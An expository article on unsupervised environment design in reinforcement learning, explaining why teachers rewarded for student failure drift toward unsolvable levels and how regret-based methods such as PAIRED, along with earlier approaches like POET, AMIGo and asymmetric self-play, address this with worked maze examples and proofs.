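# Unsolvable and trivial levels in unsupervised environment design, and regret-based remedies

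## How a teacher chooses levels for a student

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. One system, the teacher, generates or selects the environments in which a second system, the student, trains. The goal is to train a student that can handle environments it has never met. The design is called unsupervised because the human designer describes a space of possible environments, such as all mazes of a certain size, but doesn't list the training tasks or predict which tasks the student will face afterwards.

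The teacher needs its own reward, which determines the environments it builds. If the reward rises whenever the student fails, the teacher scores highest by building environments that nobody can solve, and the student learns nothing in them. Much of the work since 2020 has instead rewarded the teacher for regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the student's own. This gap is zero in an impossible environment. PAIRED, the first method of this kind, estimates the gap with a second student, while prioritized level replay keeps environments with a large estimated gap and returns the student to them.

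*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" and its formal framework, and tested the ideas on a small grid maze.

### The maze and its vocabulary

The maze is a grid of 15 × 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 free tiles. The teacher places one object at a time, starting with the student's starting position, then the goal, then 50 wall blocks. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so the finished maze may have fewer than 50. Before each placement, the teacher receives an image of the whole grid so far, the current step number, and a random vector that lets it vary the mazes it builds.

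The student has much less information. It observes a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces, and it has T steps to find the goal. If it reaches the goal at step M, its reward is 1 − 0.9 × (M/T); otherwise the reward is 0. With a limit of 250 steps, which Dennis and colleagues used in some of their experiments, a student that reaches the goal at step 25 receives 0.91, and one that reaches it at step 125 receives 0.55.

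A level is one fully specified version of an environment: here, a finished maze with its start, goal and walls fixed. Counting the possible placements gives more than 10^47 levels, far too many to train on in turn. A policy is the student's rule for acting, which turns what it has observed into probabilities for its next action. In the maze the policy is a neural network with a memory, because a 5 by 5 view does not show the student where it has already been. The return is the total reward that the student collects in one episode, that is, one attempt at a level:

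U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The maze gives a single reward, when the student reaches the goal, so without discounting the return equals that reward.

Researchers usually describe an environment that an agent sees only in part as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, a discount factor and three functions, which give the probabilities of the next state after each action, what the agent observes in each state, and the reward. Dennis and colleagues added a set Θ of free parameters that affect the transitions between states, and called the result an underspecified POMDP, or UPOMDP. Choosing a value θ from Θ produces an ordinary POMDP, which is called a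 level. In the maze, θ is the list of placements. θ can also change from one time step to the next, as when a teacher applies varying forces to the joints of a simulated robot.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) points out that the standard UPOMDP does not show θ to the student. The student has to act well in a maze without its map, and two different mazes may look the same from where the student stands.

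Training is a loop in which the teacher proposes levels, the student plays them and updates its policy, and the teacher then proposes levels for the updated policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes the teacher as maximising a utility that depends on the student's policy and the level, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this formulation. The utility now has several versions, and *DiscoGen* (2026) lists regret alongside scores that researchers adopted mainly because they worked in experiments. A teacher may simply draw random levels, score them by how the student performs, and keep the highest-scoring ones.

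Other automatic curricula also have a teacher and a student, but Jiang explains that they assume the designer knows the target tasks, so the teacher can aim for progress on those. UED doesn't assume this, so researchers judge the student by zero-shot transfer, which is how well it performs, without further learning, on unseen levels such as hand-drawn mazes.

### Levels that teach nothing

An unsolvable level is one on which no policy can succeed. Such levels are easy to make because the teacher has 50 blocks, and two are enough to seal off a goal in a corner of the maze. A trivial level is one the student already solves every time, such as a maze with the goal directly in front of the starting position.

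A reinforcement learner gains nothing from an unsolvable or trivial level, because it learns from differences between outcomes. The students in the experiments of Dennis and colleagues and of Jiang learn by proximal policy optimisation, a method that adjusts the policy network in small steps. The student plays a batch of episodes while a second network predicts the return it should expect from each situation. Actions become more probable when they lead to a higher return than predicted, and less probable when they lead to a lower one. In a sealed maze, every attempt has a return of 0. The prediction settles at 0 too, so there is no difference to learn from and no action becomes more probable relative to the others. The same happens in the trivial maze, where every attempt has a return of about 0.996.

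If a level ends in either success or failure and the student succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p). This variance is zero when the student always fails (p = 0) or always succeeds (p = 1), and largest at p = ½. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* calls this quantity learnability and uses it to choose training levels.

A sealed maze is useless to every student at every stage of training, while a trivial maze may have been useful earlier. Some solvable mazes are so far beyond the student that it never reaches the goal. For now they yield zero reward on every attempt, just as a sealed maze does, but they may become useful later. A teacher cannot tell them apart from impossible mazes by looking only at the student's failures.

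### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

A designer who does not know which levels the student will face has to make what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance, a choice among options when one cannot assign probabilities to the states of the world. Milnor (1951) studied criteria for such choices axiomatically in *Games Against Nature*. In UED, the options are policies and the states of the world are levels. Dennis and colleagues matched three classical decision rules with three ways a teacher can choose levels.

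| Rule | Policy it selects | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return, with all levels equally likely | Domain randomization: levels drawn at random |
| Maximin (Wald) | Highest return on its own worst level | Minimax adversary: a teacher whose reward rises as the student's return falls |
| Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest regret on its own worst level | A teacher whose reward is the student's regret |

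The correspondence goes beyond these three. Dennis and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many levels and policies, almost any sensible ranking of policies amounts to maximising expected return under some distribution of levels that depends on the policy. The conditions for a sensible ranking are weak. The main one is that a policy must rank below another if its best result is worse than the other's worst. Choosing a teacher therefore means choosing a decision rule, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way. The proof shows that a suitable distribution exists, but not how a teacher could learn to produce it.

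Laplace's principle, from 1774, treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Its counterpart, domain randomization, samples levels at random and ignores the student, so in Samvelyan's terms the teacher's utility is a constant. It takes little computation, and Jiang notes that it is often a strong baseline. But what counts as equally likely depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with two options and two states. The first option yields 8 or 2 and the second yields 1 or 7, so the averages are 5 and 4. If one splits the second state into two identical halves and treats all three states as equally likely, the averages become 4 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Similarly, a teacher can sample uniformly over wall positions or over whole mazes.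 If it draws 50 wall positions independently, it will pick some tiles more than once and lay about 43 blocks on average. If it gives every distinct maze of up to 50 blocks the same chance, it will lay about 49.

A policy can also have the highest average score and still fail on some levels. Dennis and colleagues describe a case with five levels in which one policy earns 75 on every level, while each of five others earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. Those five policies average 80, so Laplace's rule selects one of them over the policy that succeeds on every level.

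Abraham Wald's maximin rule judges a policy only by its worst case. In training, a minimax adversary searches for the level with the lowest return, and the student tries to raise that return. This is a reasonable way to prepare for the worst if every level is solvable, but it can fail when some are not. In a second example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and another earns 100 on the first and −1 on the second. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst case is 0 rather than −1. In a maze version of this example, the second level has a sealed goal and the −1 is a small penalty for searching, so a student following maximin would stand still. The maze's actual reward never falls below 0, so once the set of levels includes one sealed maze, every policy has a worst case of 0, and maximin rates a perfect navigator no higher than a student that turns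 on the spot.

### Regret

Leonard Savage's rule, published in 1951, changes what counts as a bad case. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

Regret(π, θ) = max U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

where U(π, θ) is the expected return of π on that level and the maximum runs over all policies π′. Two mazes with the 250-step limit show the effect:

- Open maze: best possible return 0.91, student's return 0.55, regret 0.36.
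- Sealed maze: best possible return 0, student's return 0, regret 0.

A minimax adversary chooses the sealed maze over the open one because the student earns less there. A teacher whose reward is the student's regret chooses the open maze, since regret is zero in a maze that no student can solve. This teacher also gets no reward from trivial levels, because a student that already plays a level perfectly has no regret there.

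A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible. This rule selects the intended policy in both examples from Dennis and colleagues. It selects the policy that earns 75 everywhere over the specialists, because that policy's worst regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100. It also selects the searcher, whose worst regret is 1, over the policy that stands still, whose worst regret is 100. Dennis and colleagues also proved that every minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some policy does so and that the spread of returns among successes, and likewise among failures, is smaller than the gap between the worst success and the best failure.

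The second condition is strict, and the maze does not meet it. Successful returns range from 0.1 to almost 1, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. The teacher still gains no regret by walling off the goal, but the theorem does not guarantee that a minimax regret student will solve every solvable maze.

Minimax regret also has drawbacks. Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy five individually plausible conditions together, and he notes that minimax regret violates two of them. It can reverse its ranking of two options when a third becomes available, because regret is measured against the best achievable result, which the new option can raise. It can also fail to prefer an option that is at least as good as another in every state and better in some, because it compares only their worst regrets. Two student policies can therefore tie even though one navigates better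 on many levels.

Regret compares the student's return with the best possible return on a level, which also causes a problem under partial observation. The policy that earns the best return may suit only that level and walk straight to a goal it has not yet seen. A student with a 5 by 5 view and no map sometimes has to search, so part of its regret may be impossible to remove.

### Where the game between teacher and student settles

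The teacher and student adapt to each other. Game theory usually models the point where such adaptation can stop as a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The game between teacher and student is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss, and the minimax theorem guarantees that a two-player zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium.

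In the game played for regret, the teacher's reward is the student's regret, which the student tries to reduce. For the student this is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the best possible return on a given level is fixed and the student lowers its regret by raising its own return. At equilibrium the student follows a minimax regret policy. Dennis and colleagues caution that systems which learn against each other do not always converge, so training may not reach that equilibrium. Computing exact regret also requires the best possible return on each level, which is rarely known in practice.

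When the teacher is rewarded for the student's failure, a sealed maze paired with any student policy is also an equilibrium. The student earns 0 whatever it does, and the teacher cannot push the return below 0, so neither can gain by changing its choice. Jiang likewise observes that maximin teachers can fully optimise their objective by proposing only impossible levels. Such a teacher maximises the reward its designers specified, and a better optimiser would probably reach this outcome sooner.

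## Before 2020: Adversaries rewarded for the student's failure

Researchers were training students against adversaries well before Dennis and colleagues named unsupervised environment design in 2020. In the simplest arrangement, the adversary's reward is the negative of the student's return. This can produce a robust student if the adversary has little power, but if the adversary can shape the whole level, the reward pushes it towards levels that nobody can solve. Several groups built safeguards against this.

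### Why the teacher ends at unsolvable levels

Every student gets a return of 0 in a sealed maze, and no maze can give less. The sealed maze is therefore at least as good for the teacher as any alternative, whatever the student's policy. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. The teacher can build the same sealed maze in every episode and earn the highest reward available without knowing anything about the student.

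The teacher's incentive to build sealed mazes grows as the student improves. Early in training, the student hardly ever reaches a goal, so the teacher gets about the same reward from most solvable mazes as from sealed ones. Suppose the student then learns to reach the goal of one maze half the time, with an average return of 0.8 when it succeeds. That maze now lowers the teacher's reward by an average of 0.4 per episode, while a sealed maze still doesn't lower it at all. The teacher therefore has an incentive to drop the maze just as the student begins to learn from it.

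Once the teacher seals every maze, its reward is at its maximum, so training no longer moves it back towards solvable levels. Jaques and Dennis (2021) observe in *PAIRED*, a short account of their work for Google's research blog, that such an adversary achieves its objective but leaves the student no opportunity to learn.

A minimax teacher favours any level on which even good play earns little, and unsolvable levels are the extreme case. Suppose long parallel walls make the shortest route to the goal 80 steps, and the student already takes it. With the 250-step limit, the student earns the best possible return, 1 − 0.9 × (80/250), or about 0.71. In a more open maze the best route takes 25 steps, but the student wanders for 60 and earns 0.78. The teacher chooses the long maze because its return is lower, although the student has nothing left to learn there.

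### How a student can lose a skill

A minimax teacher can also make a student abandon something it already does well, as the example with two policies and two levels from Dennis and colleagues shows. They count returns from 75 to 100 as success and from −1 to 0 as failure, so success is possible only on level 1.

| Policy | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Regret on level 1 | Regret on level 2 | Worst regret |
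|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each regret is the best possible return on that level, 100 or 0, minus the policy's return. Maximin selects policy A, and minimax regret selects policy B, which succeeds on every solvable level.

Suppose a student starts with policy B. A minimax teacher would lose 100 points by proposing level 1 and gain 1 by proposing level 2, so it proposes only level 2. The student scores one point higher there with policy A, so ordinary reinforcement learning moves it toward A. Once it has settled on A, neither side can gain by changing its choice, even though the student would score 100 points higher on level 1 with B.

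The student would have stayed with B if level 1 had come up even 1% of the time. If level 1 came up with probability q, B would earn 100q − (1 − q) on average, which is more than A's 0 whenever q is above 1/101. But maximin would still select A if B earned a million on level 1, because the maximin choice depends only on the worst return.

### Where a worst-case teacher works

Engineers have good reasons to design for the worst case. A walking robot's controller has to cope with bumps, slippery floors and errors in its designers' model, and a single fall may outweigh the benefit of many smooth runs. H∞ control, an established method in control theory, treats nature as an opponent that chooses disturbances in a zero-sum game. Morimoto and Doya had applied this formulation to reinforcement learning by 2005.

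Minimax suits such problems when a good policy can withstand every disturbance the adversary may choose. A teacher makes the same choices under minimax and minimax regret if the best achievable return is the same number c on every level. Regret is then c − U(π, θ), so the level with the lowest return also has the highest regret. Small disturbances nearly meet this condition because a good controller still earns almost its full return, whereas sealed mazes are far from meeting it.

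Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to five simulated machines. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected pushes against the direction of motion. Their adversary applies forces at points chosen in advance, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker. At each step, it observes the same state as the student and receives the negative of the student's reward. The student and adversary train in turns, each held fixed while the other learns.

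The adversary found sensible attacks, such as pushing a pole further over when it was already leaning and the cart balancing it stood still. Adversarial training also helped on some tasks with no adversary at test time. The best adversarially trained policy earned 5,854 on the walker, against 5,418 for the best policy from ordinary training, and 5,444 against 5,093 on a running robot called HalfCheetah. On the hopper and a swimming robot, the best policies were nearly level, with ordinary training slightly ahead. The gains were clearer in robustness, which was the main purpose. When Pinto and colleagues changed both mass and friction after training, the adversarially trained policies did better at most combinations. Five years later, the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) still listed the method among the most popular ways to handle uncertainty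 about the environment.

A limit on the adversary's strength keeps the task possible. Pinto and colleagues wanted to raise the average return over the worst fraction of conditions (the conditional value at risk). The maximum force determines how bad those conditions are, and with no force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the student from completing the task. Dennis and colleagues saw this happen in 2020 with a hopper, whose reward fell to zero once the minimax adversary reached full strength.

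Someone has to find the right limit, which depends on the machine and on the student's skill, since a push that trains an experienced walker may knock a beginner over every time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces the fixed limit with one that adapts during training, so that the student meets progressively harder conditions. In experiments on two tasks, its method outperformed the robust and non-robust methods used for comparison.

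Limiting an adversary's strength also works better when it applies forces than when it places walls. Reducing the maximum force usually makes the task gradually easier. In the maze, two blocks can seal off a goal in a corner, so only a one-block limit rules out unsolvable mazes, and that limit would also rule out nearly every maze worth training on.

### Thresholds on difficulty

Another approach is to let the level generator propose anything and then check how the student does. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* to build obstacle courses of gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground for a simulated two-legged walker. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

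POET starts with flat ground and builds up a population of courses, each paired with a walker that trains on it. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, that course can serve as a parent. POET makes up to 512 candidate courses at a time by randomly changing the parents' obstacles, for example by widening a gap. It keeps a candidate only if the walker tested on it scores between 50 and 300. If too many candidates pass, those with the lowest scores enter first, so POET favours hard courses, as a minimax adversary would, but rejects those where the walker scores below 50. POET also regularly tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another.

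The lower threshold removes courses on which the walker gets almost nowhere, even if they are solvable. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on five hard courses that POET had made and solved. The walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, which earned few points but avoided the penalty for falling. The best score on each course, out of five attempts, was between 13.6 and 39.6. A beginner would have scored below the threshold on all five courses. POET had reached them through a series of easier courses.

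The floor therefore tests whether a course suits the current walkers, not whether anyone can finish it. A walker earns points for distance, so it could score more than 50 on a course with an uncrossable gap halfway along by walking to the edge. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a loose test. An earlier method by Brant and Stanley, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if at least one current solver could already complete it. This guarantees that every maze kept is solvable, but it also rejects a maze slightly beyond the current solvers, even if one of them could learn it with a little training. POET keeps such levels, at some risk of keeping an unsolvable one. When the population is full, it removes the oldest courses.

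Wang and colleagues compared POET with a direct curriculum, which made one course harder in small steps until it matched a course that POET had solved. With the same amount of training, the direct curriculum often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. Without the exchange of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

POET needed a lot of computation, however, with each of the main runs taking about ten days on 256 processor cores. Dennis and colleagues object that it wastes much of this computation on levels that it then discards, and that its designers have to choose the thresholds by hand. A score of 50 has no meaning outside this reward function; in the maze, no return exceeds 1. Each of POET's walkers is trained for its own course, and Wang and colleagues did not set out to produce one student that could handle unseen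 levels. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), concedes that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

Success rates give a threshold that carries over more easily between tasks. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) kept the environment fixed and varied the place the student had to reach. They considered a goal suitable if the student currently reached it between 10% and 90% of the time. Such goals have a learnability, p(1 − p), of at least 0.09, where the maximum is 0.25. Results were much the same with any lower limit up to 25% and any upper limit above 75%.

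Florensa and colleagues trained a generator network to propose suitable goals. After each round of training, they labelled the goals just attempted according to whether their success rates fell inside the band. A second network, the discriminator, learned to recognise suitable goals from these labels, and the generator learned to produce goals that the discriminator would classify as suitable. A third of the goals in each round came from earlier rounds, so that the student would not forget them. In experiments with a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze, the proposed goals moved through the maze as the robot improved. Only about 20% were at the right difficulty at any time, but the robot still learned faster than with uniformly random goals.

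Their most direct test of impossible goals used a point moving in spaces of up to six dimensions, where it could reach only a narrow region. In six dimensions, that region was about 0.02% of the space, so almost all randomly chosen goals were unreachable. With random goals, performance fell steeply as the number of dimensions grew. It fell much less with the trained generator, which proposed mostly goals near those the student had already reached.

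This guard has three drawbacks. Estimating a success rate takes several attempts at each goal. The generator also needs special initialization, because an untrained student fails at nearly every random goal, so the labels contain no examples of suitable goals. Florensa and colleagues solved this by first training the generator to propose places that the untrained student happened to visit. Finally, the method assumes that skill at one goal carries over to nearby goals, and that some policy can reliably reach every feasible goal. The first assumption is reasonable for positions on a floor, but in a maze one extra block can make an easy level impossible. Without the second, a goal that chance limits to 50% success would stay inside the band even after the student had learned all it could.

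Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, used a moving threshold. AMIGo's teacher proposes goals within randomly generated environments, and its objective is "constructively adversarial", meaning goals should become harder while remaining achievable. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the teacher's reward depends on whether the student takes more or fewer steps than a threshold. Campero and colleagues raise the threshold by one step only after the student has reached goals in more steps than the threshold ten times in a row. With a threshold of 20, a goal that takes the student 12 steps is too easy, while one that takes 30 is a suitable challenge. When the threshold reaches 40, the 30-step goal is also too easy.

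This way, the teacher doesn't need to estimate success rates, and the threshold rises only as the student progresses. But the number of steps measures difficulty only roughly. A student may need 40 steps to walk down a corridor it has mastered and only 10 to pass through a door it rarely finds.

### Tasks the proposer must complete first

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, used no difficulty threshold. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same body. Alice acts first. In one version, Bob must then return to the starting state. In the other, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state where Alice stopped. Alice can propose only tasks that Alice has just carried out, so in a resettable, predictable environment they are possible for Bob too.

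Their rewards depend on time. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, then

R_B = −c × t_B

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where c is a scaling constant. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps left in the episode. In one of the experiments, an episode lasted at most 80 steps. If Alice stops after 10 steps and Bob fails, t_B is 70 and Alice earns 60c. If Alice takes 30 steps before Bob fails, the reward is only 20c, and from 40 steps onwards it is zero. Alice therefore does best with the quickest task that Bob cannot yet complete. In a grid maze with a light switch, a key and a door, Alice first touched nothing, then one object, and later two or three.

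Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that, at equilibrium, Bob knows the fastest route between any two states. The argument covers environments with finitely many states and predictable transitions, where the starting states cover the whole space and Bob can always repeat or undo Alice's actions. Alice must earn nothing at equilibrium, because a positive reward would mean that Bob was slower than Alice on some task and could improve. If Bob were still slower than necessary on some other task, Alice could do that task by the fastest route, propose it and earn a positive reward, which is a contradiction.

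The guarantee no longer holds when the policies are neural networks trained with small updates. When the two policies controlled a simulated worm, Alice came to prefer one direction, so Bob mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute this to Alice's reward, which favours finding the single hardest task for Bob over covering many different ones. They suggest training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike. Florensa and colleagues add that Alice needs as many practice episodes as Bob, which at least doubles the experience required.

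Having to act first also limits the tasks Alice can propose. Undoing a task can be much easier than doing it, as when a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley but can roll back down. For that problem, Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the version in which Bob repeats the task, which requires an environment that can be reset. Alice can open a door or switch off a light, but she cannot move the walls. Dennis and colleagues saw this as the main limitation. The tasks are solvable because they are paths through an existing environment, so the method cannot generate new mazes.

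## 2020: PAIRED pays the teacher for the gap between two students

Dennis and colleagues kept the second learner from asymmetric self-play, which shows what is possible, but had a separate network build the levels. They named their method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The protagonist is the student that the designer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second student that plays the same levels. The network that builds the levels is the teacher, and its reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

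This difference is a proxy for regret, with the antagonist's return replacing the best possible return, which is unknown. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a newer method, describes PAIRED as the first principled approach to unsupervised environment design. It also calls training an explicit antagonist inefficient, a drawback that prioritized level replay later avoided.

### One round of training

All three networks start with random weights. Each round of training has four steps:

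1. The teacher builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's highest return. The result is the estimated regret.
4. All three networks update. The teacher and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

Suppose each student makes four attempts at a maze with the 250-step limit. The antagonist fails twice and reaches the goal twice, once in 25 steps for a return of 0.91 and once in 50 steps for 0.82. The protagonist reaches it once, in 125 steps, for a return of 0.55. The teacher's reward is the difference between the antagonist's best return, 0.91, and the protagonist's average, about 0.14, which is about 0.77.

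The estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt because regret compares the protagonist with what is achievable, and a single success shows that a maze can be solved. Dennis and colleagues found that this also made the teacher's reward less noisy. In a maze, the same moves always lead to the same place, so some policy could repeat any return the antagonist has achieved once. Apart from chance variation in the protagonist's average, the estimate therefore cannot exceed the true regret, but it is too low whenever the antagonist's best attempt is not optimal.

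Each student can change the regret estimate only through its own return, so Dennis and colleagues could train the students on either regret or the ordinary maze reward, and they tried both. A student that reaches the goal in 60 steps earns 0.784. If the other student's best return is 0.91, subtracting it at the end leaves −0.126, which in effect punishes the student for reaching the goal. They instead subtracted 0.91/250 at every step of the 250-step episode. The student that arrives after 60 steps then keeps about 0.57, while one that never arrives loses the full 0.91.

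Students trained on the ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes than those trained on regret. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is too noisy a reward, because it varies with the performance of another student that the learner cannot observe. But the students that did best on unseen test mazes had trained on regret, so the comparison does not settle which reward is better. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes PAIRED with both students maximising their own returns.

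### What the teacher earns from each level

The table shows the teacher's reward for each of six mazes with the 250-step limit. For simplicity, each student gets the same result on every attempt at a given maze.

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal one step ahead, both reach it | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0 |
| 100-step route, neither reaches the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
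| 25-step route, antagonist takes 25 steps and protagonist 125 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 100-step route, only the antagonist reaches the goal | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 10-step route, only the antagonist reaches the goal | 0.964 | 0 | 0.964 |

The teacher gets no reward for a sealed maze, however good or bad the antagonist is, because neither student can score in it. It also gets none for a level that both students have mastered. A weak antagonist can, however, leave the teacher without reward for a solvable maze, as in the third row, where the antagonist cannot solve the maze yet.

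Among the mazes that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves, the teacher's reward is highest for the one with the shortest route. The antagonist scores 1 − 0.9 × (10/250) = 0.964 on the 10-step route and 1 − 0.9 × (100/250) = 0.64 on the 100-step route. The protagonist scores zero on both, so these scores are also the regret. Jaques and Dennis explain the effect with the extreme case of a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores zero on every level. Regret then depends only on how quickly a level can be completed, so failing an easy level causes more regret than failing a hard one.

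The teacher's reward for the easy maze falls as the protagonist improves. If the protagonist reaches the goal of the 10-step maze with probability p, and takes 10 steps when it does, the reward is 0.964 × (1 − p). This drops below 0.64 once p passes about 0.34, and the 100-step maze then gives the higher reward. With mazes of intermediate length, the teacher can increase the difficulty more gradually. If the protagonist forgets an easy maze, the regret there rises again, which gives the teacher a reason to return to it. A minimax adversary gets the same reward from every maze that the protagonist always fails, so it has no reason to prefer the easier ones.

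The ordering depends on the bonus for speed. If every success gave a reward of 1, the teacher's reward would be 1 for both the 10-step and 100-step mazes, and it would have no reason to start with the easier one. Discounting can have a similar effect to the bonus. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Dennis and colleagues used in training, a reward keeps about 95% of its value if it is 10 steps away and about 61% if it is 100 steps away.

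### When minimax regret guarantees success

Dennis and colleagues proved two main theorems in support of PAIRED. Theorem 1 is the guarantee already mentioned, that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Successes lie between S_min and S_max, failures lie between F_min and F_max, and C is the positive gap S_min − F_max between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem makes three assumptions:

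- Successes differ from one another by less than C, so S_max − S_min < C.
- Failures differ from one another by less than C, so F_max − F_min < C.
- At least one policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

The proof starts with the policy in the third assumption. Its return and the best possible return are both successes on a solvable level and both failures on an unsolvable one, so its regret is less than C on every level. The largest regret of a minimax regret policy must therefore also be less than C. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, because it earns at most F_max when at least S_min was possible. A minimax regret policy therefore cannot fail a solvable level.

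Because the maze reward breaks the first assumption, minimax regret can select a policy that fails a solvable maze. Suppose there are only two policies to choose from. The first solves every maze but takes 240 steps on one with a 10-step route, where it earns 0.136 and has a regret of 0.828. The second plays every maze perfectly except one with a 100-step route, which it fails, so its largest regret is 0.64. Minimax regret selects the second policy because its largest regret is lower.

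A smaller bonus for speed would meet the assumption. If the reward for success were 1 − 0.4 × (M/T), successes would score between 0.6 and 1, and the gap between the lowest success and failure would be 0.6. The easiest unsolved maze would still give the teacher the largest reward, but by a smaller margin, with 0.984 for a 10-step route and 0.84 for a 100-step route. The third assumption could still fail, because a student that has to search a maze without a map may run out of steps.

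### Why the teacher and antagonist must act as a team

Theorem 2 connects PAIRED's three-player game to minimax regret. It assumes that the players are at a Nash equilibrium and that the teacher and antagonist are jointly playing a best response to the protagonist, so they could not widen the gap even by changing the level and the antagonist's policy together. Under these assumptions, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy.

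The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as one player that chooses both a level and an antagonist policy. This player and the protagonist may each choose at random among several options, in which case the payoffs are averages.

1. The team's payoff is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The protagonist's payoff is the negative of this, so the game between them is zero-sum.
2. Let v be the team's payoff at equilibrium. By assumption, no other level and antagonist policy would give the team more than v against this protagonist. The best antagonist policy on any level earns the best possible return there, so v is the protagonist's largest regret over all levels.
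3. Now give the protagonist any other policy and leave the team's choices unchanged. The protagonist could not gain by changing its policy, so the team still receives at least v. The new policy's largest regret is therefore at least v as well.
4. No policy has a largest regret smaller than v, so the protagonist's original policy is a minimax regret policy.

Dennis and colleagues replace the third step with the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Both versions of the proof work only if the team plays a joint best response. An ordinary Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this, because it only rules out gains from one player changing its strategy alone.

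### An equilibrium in which nobody learns

A simple case shows what can go wrong without the assumption of a joint best response. Suppose both students turn on the spot and never reach a goal, and the teacher builds a sealed maze. We can then check what happens if one player changes its strategy while the other two keep theirs.

| Player that changes | What it can try | Gap between the students afterwards |
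|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Any policy, but the maze is sealed | 0 |
| Antagonist | Any policy, but the maze is sealed | 0 |
| Teacher | Any maze, but both students turn on the spot | 0 |

No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the protagonist is about as bad as a student can be. In a maze with the goal one step ahead, its regret would be 0.996. The teacher and antagonist could gain by changing together. If the teacher built an open maze and the antagonist learned to cross it in 25 steps, the gap would rise to 0.91. Theorem 2 excludes this equilibrium because the teacher and antagonist are not playing a joint best response.

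Dennis and colleagues also proved a weaker result, Theorem 10, which assumes only a Nash equilibrium. At any such equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist can always copy the antagonist's policy, which would reduce the gap to zero, so the gap at equilibrium cannot be positive. The teacher would switch to any level with a positive gap, so no such level can exist. The equilibrium with two useless students satisfies this theorem because both earn 0 everywhere, so the theorem does not guarantee that the protagonist can solve any level.

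Theorem 10 also implies that a sealed maze is always among the teacher's best choices at such an equilibrium, because it gives the teacher a reward of zero and no level gives more. Rewarding the teacher for the gap removes the advantage that unsolvable levels had under minimax, but it does not penalise them. The teacher has a reason to avoid them only while the antagonist outscores the protagonist on some solvable level.

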